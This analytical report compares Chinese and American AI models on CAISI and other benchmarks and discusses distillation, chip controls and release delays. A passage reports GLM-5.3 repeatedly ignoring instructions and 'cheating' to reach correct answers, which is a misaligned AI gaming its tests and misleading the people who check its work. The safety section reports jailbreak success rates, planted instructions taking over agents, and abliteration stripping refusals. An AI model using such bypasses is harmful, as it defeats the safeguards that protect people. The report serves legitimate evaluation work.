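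| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 97 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
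| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |

To combine the tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

A program then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

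The two newest evaluations cover only cybersecurity. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but performed far below the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In September CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 and found it the strongest open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, according to an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

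In early December, GLM-5.3 was still the newest Chinese model on NIST's list of evaluations. CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had published nothing on Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max, GLM-5.4 or MiniMax M4, so its latest broad comparison was five months old.

In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model did comparable work for 35% less than DeepSeek's V3.1. In 2026, it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model of similar ability and price. DeepSeek charges more than OpenAI for new input but less than a fifth as much for input it has recently processed. Agents resend the same conversation at every step, so more of their input is charged at the lower rate, and the cost comparison depends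 heavily on the kind of work.

### How the choice of tests and hosting changes the result

DeepSeek's report on V4 put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months. Both can be accurate, because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 2 points on the three mathematics competitions in CAISI's set, but by an average of 35 points on the hacking challenges, PortBench, and ARC-AGI-2.

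One possible reason is that developers train on public test questions or close copies of them. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, and V4 Pro did badly on both. But the hacking challenges are public, and V4 Pro trailed by even more on those. Training on test questions therefore explains only part of the pattern. The Chinese models also seem weaker at long tasks in which they have to act, observe the result and try again.

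CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, so it could not pick the unflattering ones afterwards, but it still had to choose how to weight them. Cybersecurity counts for a fifth of V4 Pro's total, as much as software engineering, although far more customers use these models for programming than for hacking. A business choosing a coding assistant would weight the tests differently than a security agency would.

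Scores also depend on how a model is hosted. CAISI downloaded the weights of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran them on rented Nvidia chips rather than using the developers' own services. It reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that its setup worked. Small details can still change a score. An answer format that Z.AI recommends raised GLM-5.2's mathematics results by 5 to 10%. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on the browser engine in Chrome, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. K3 scored 32% on the same test.

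The two institutes tested K3 before Moonshot had published its weights, and the hosting arrangement allowed them to run only some tests. K3's overall cyber rating is therefore based on ExploitBench's 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the others.

CAISI also turned off the external safety filters on American models when it measured their abilities. This is a fair way to compare what developers can build. But the public gets more restricted versions of Claude and GPT, while anyone can run GLM-5.2 without filters, so the practical gap for a hacker is smaller than the gap in scores.

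### How many months behind

Several groups have converted test results into time by asking when an American model first reached the same level.

| Source | Chinese models | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 or 7 months, depending on the test |
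| Epoch AI, all subjects | Best models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

UK AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones, which in practice means Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI published its average in January 2026, based on an index that combines dozens of benchmarks much as CAISI's does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found in April that the lag had stayed roughly constant.

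The drop from eight months to six between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 is weak evidence that the gap narrowed. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro is 28 points, or about two weeks of progress at the rate the best American score rose in the eight months after GPT-5 (roughly 460 points). But that margin covers only chance variation within the chosen tests, and another set of tests could move the estimate by months, as DeepSeek's did. CAISI also tends to test a Chinese model just after its release, when the lag is shortest. The lag then grows by a month for every month without a better Chinese model.

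Release dates also distort the comparison. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because of its hacking skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) notes that comparable Chinese models could reach the public sooner. Comparing public releases would then make Chinese developers look closer to US developers than comparing what each side has built.

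Artificial Analysis measures the gap in points, so converting it to months requires an assumed rate of progress. At the rate the top American score rose over the previous six weeks, the 18-point lead on 8 December equals just under four months. At half that rate, it equals more than seven. A single jump in the score isn't enough to establish the rate, so the index shows that the gap widened in the autumn but not by how many months.

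Epoch AI attributes the lag mainly to differences in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI together. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for part of a tenfold disadvantage but not all of it, and considers the gap unlikely to narrow over the next two or three years. Tang Jie of Z.AI said the gap might be widening.

A constant lag during years of tightening controls does not show whether the controls worked. Chinese developers might have caught up without them, but it is equally possible that the lag would have been the same, because American companies had more money and a head start.

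### Why scores can understate differences in use

Scores of 97% and 100% on a mathematics test are too close to the maximum to reveal much difference between two models, which can still perform very differently on harder work.

Long tasks also magnify small differences between models. Suppose a job takes 32 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 72% of such jobs, while one that does so 97% of the time finishes 38%. The institutes' simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two best American models completed it in six and seven.

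Partial credit can also hide a difference in the ability to produce a working exploit. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench by completing earlier stages of building an attack, but it never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The best American models reached that stage in 20 of 41 tasks on average.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. That is plausible if the teacher models refused such requests, leaving K3 few examples to learn from. Moonshot may also have given the subject little attention. Z.AI's next model showed that a developer can improve quickly. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.AI used the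 same pretrained model for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2 and extended only the later training, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*.

Test scores also may not show how a model got its answer. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, a record for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions and "cheated", according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A test that checks only the final answer gives full marks to work done this way, even though a customer might not accept it.

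CAISI's results for V4 Pro fit fairly well with the White House memo's claim that distilled models only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks." But the blog post *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports a counterexample. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from, at finding security holes that the testers had already found in real systems, including one at a large American bank. The test is private, so nobody else can repeat it, and CAISI rated even the next version, GLM-5.2, only level with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. Still, finding holes in real systems suggests that the model's ability extends beyond benchmarks.

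Test scores may overstate the difference between models for simple work. A company that uses a model to sort customer emails gains little from the model's ability to attack a network, and may prefer the cheaper one.

### Do distilled models lose their safety behavior?

American officials and Anthropic argue that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. CAISI's first evaluation seems to support this claim. With a common jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material.

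GLM-5.2 did much better, refusing most of CAISI's malicious hacking requests even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 known attacks took control of it when it was acting as an agent. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits without stating a harmful purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits either. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that all failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and try to reproduce the result.

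The gap in refusals is therefore real, although distillation is not the most likely cause. A pretrained model does not refuse requests by default, so its developer has to train it to. If the developer collects only Claude's answers about coding and mathematics, the data will contain few refusals for the new model to learn from. The developer can fix this by adding its own examples. Such data could also do harm, since Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken refusals a model has already learned. A developer can avoid much of that by doing safety training afterwards.

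The American figures also reflect filters outside the models. In its safety tests on GLM-5.2, CAISI left the American companies' external filters on and ran the Chinese models without any, as a user who downloads them would. Distillation cannot copy such filters because they are not part of the teacher model. Even good refusal training offers limited protection once a model's weights are public, because users can remove it with a technique called abliteration.

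Distillation alone may not explain how easily a model can be jailbroken. US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI of distillation, yet Z.AI's GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak than DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi models in the same comparison. Developers can also train models to follow the restrictions they care about. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, and 7% in English.

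Z.AI, for example, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, shared the model with selected partners first and trained it to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. An AI governance researcher in Beijing told them he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying weights over safety. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, points out that these restrictions were temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their strongest hacking models. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, has also run its own safety benchmark since April 2024, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

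The claim that distillation itself strips safeguards will remain unproven until someone tests it directly. Researchers could do this by fine-tuning one copy of a pretrained model on Claude's answers and another on examples from elsewhere, giving both the same safety training, and counting how often each refuses.

### DeepSeek's long wait for V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, sixteen months after V3. The Financial Times had reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's success. Because of repeated technical problems, DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running finished models. The Information reported in January 2026 that V4 would appear in mid-February, but the model came out about two months later than that.

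At the launch, DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end computing power limited how many V4 Pro requests it could handle. It expected to cut the price once Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume later that year. The statement is unusually good evidence that chips were scarce, because a company has little to gain from telling customers about a shortage. However, it concerns running the model rather than training it. DeepSeek did not disclose how much of V4's pretraining used each kind of chip, so the American allegation about smuggled Blackwells remains unresolved.

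The chip controls probably contributed to the delay, partly because of how Beijing responded to them. Without the controls, Chinese officials would have had less reason to push Huawei's chips on DeepSeek, which knew how to use Nvidia's. DeepSeek was also busy with other work, updating V3 several times in 2025. The defenses that American companies announced in 2026 came too late to explain much of the delay.

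### GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's schedule

On 26 November 2026, Reuters reported that Z.AI had fallen behind with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Two unnamed people said Z.AI had planned to release the model that month. One of them attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule on rented computing power could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI did not immediately respond.

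Reuters also reported that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. BIS reviews license applications case by case, so a complete loss is only one possible outcome.

The sources may know a great deal, but readers cannot tell what they saw or why they spoke. Someone at a company whose model is late might prefer to blame Washington rather than a failed training run, and a company that wants support from Beijing could benefit from warning about lost computing power. The admission that safeguards against distillation caused a delay comes from only one person, but it is more credible because it is awkward for Z.AI, implying that the company had been relying on other models' answers.

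Z.AI kept releasing models. Reuters says it launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November, while a price tracker lists the open-weight release as 2 December. GLM-5.4 builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.AI says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.4 came within five points of the much larger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The rule can hardly have started the delay, though it may lengthen it. It took effect on 19 November, and the anonymous source said that Z.AI had hoped to finish training by the end of the year. A model still in training in late November was already too late for a November release.

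The model's size is another possible explanation. GLM-5.5 would have roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4. A larger model needs more computing power, and problems that did not appear at a smaller scale can force engineers to restart part of the training. Moonshot had released a model of nearly that size in July, so a Chinese developer can build one, but Z.AI had less experience at that scale.

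These causes also reinforce one another. A developer that can no longer get good answers from Claude can generate examples with its own model and rely more on reinforcement learning, but both take chips. Stronger defenses therefore worsen a shortage of computing power, as does a larger model. Even Z.AI's managers might find it hard to say how many weeks each cause added.

### What to look for in the first half of 2027

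The explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips and rentals | Developers that rent abroad slow down most, and services become scarcer or more expensive | Moonshot keeps its pace after losing its rented chips |
| Defenses against distillation | Progress on agent tasks slows even in small models | Small models keep improving quickly without new American answers |
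| Larger models | GLM-5.5 is late but much better than GLM-5.4, and smaller models stay on schedule | Small models slip just as much |
| Ordinary slippage | GLM-5.5 appears by March and other developers are unaffected | Several developers fall behind at once |

Moonshot's schedule is a useful test if one counts the releases consistently. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that six-month interval, the next major model would be due in mid-January 2027, or around April if K3.1 Pro, which was out by October, counts as a major release.

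An on-time release from Moonshot in January would be weak evidence about the effect of the November rule. Existing rentals above the threshold can continue without a license until 17 February, and a large training run takes months, so Moonshot could have trained the model almost entirely under the old conditions. Releases from May or June onward would be better evidence, provided BIS has by then decided enough license applications to show whether Chinese developers have lost access to the chips.

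The gap between Chinese and American models is a poor indicator of whether the US measures are working, because it also grows when American developers speed up. A better indicator is how quickly new Chinese models improve on a fixed set of unpublished tasks. CAISI has baseline results on one such set, PortBench, where V4 Pro scored 44% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. If it tested GLM-5.4 and GLM-5.5 under the same conditions, the results would show whether Z.AI's progress had slowed, and whether it had slowed as much for the smaller model as for the larger one.
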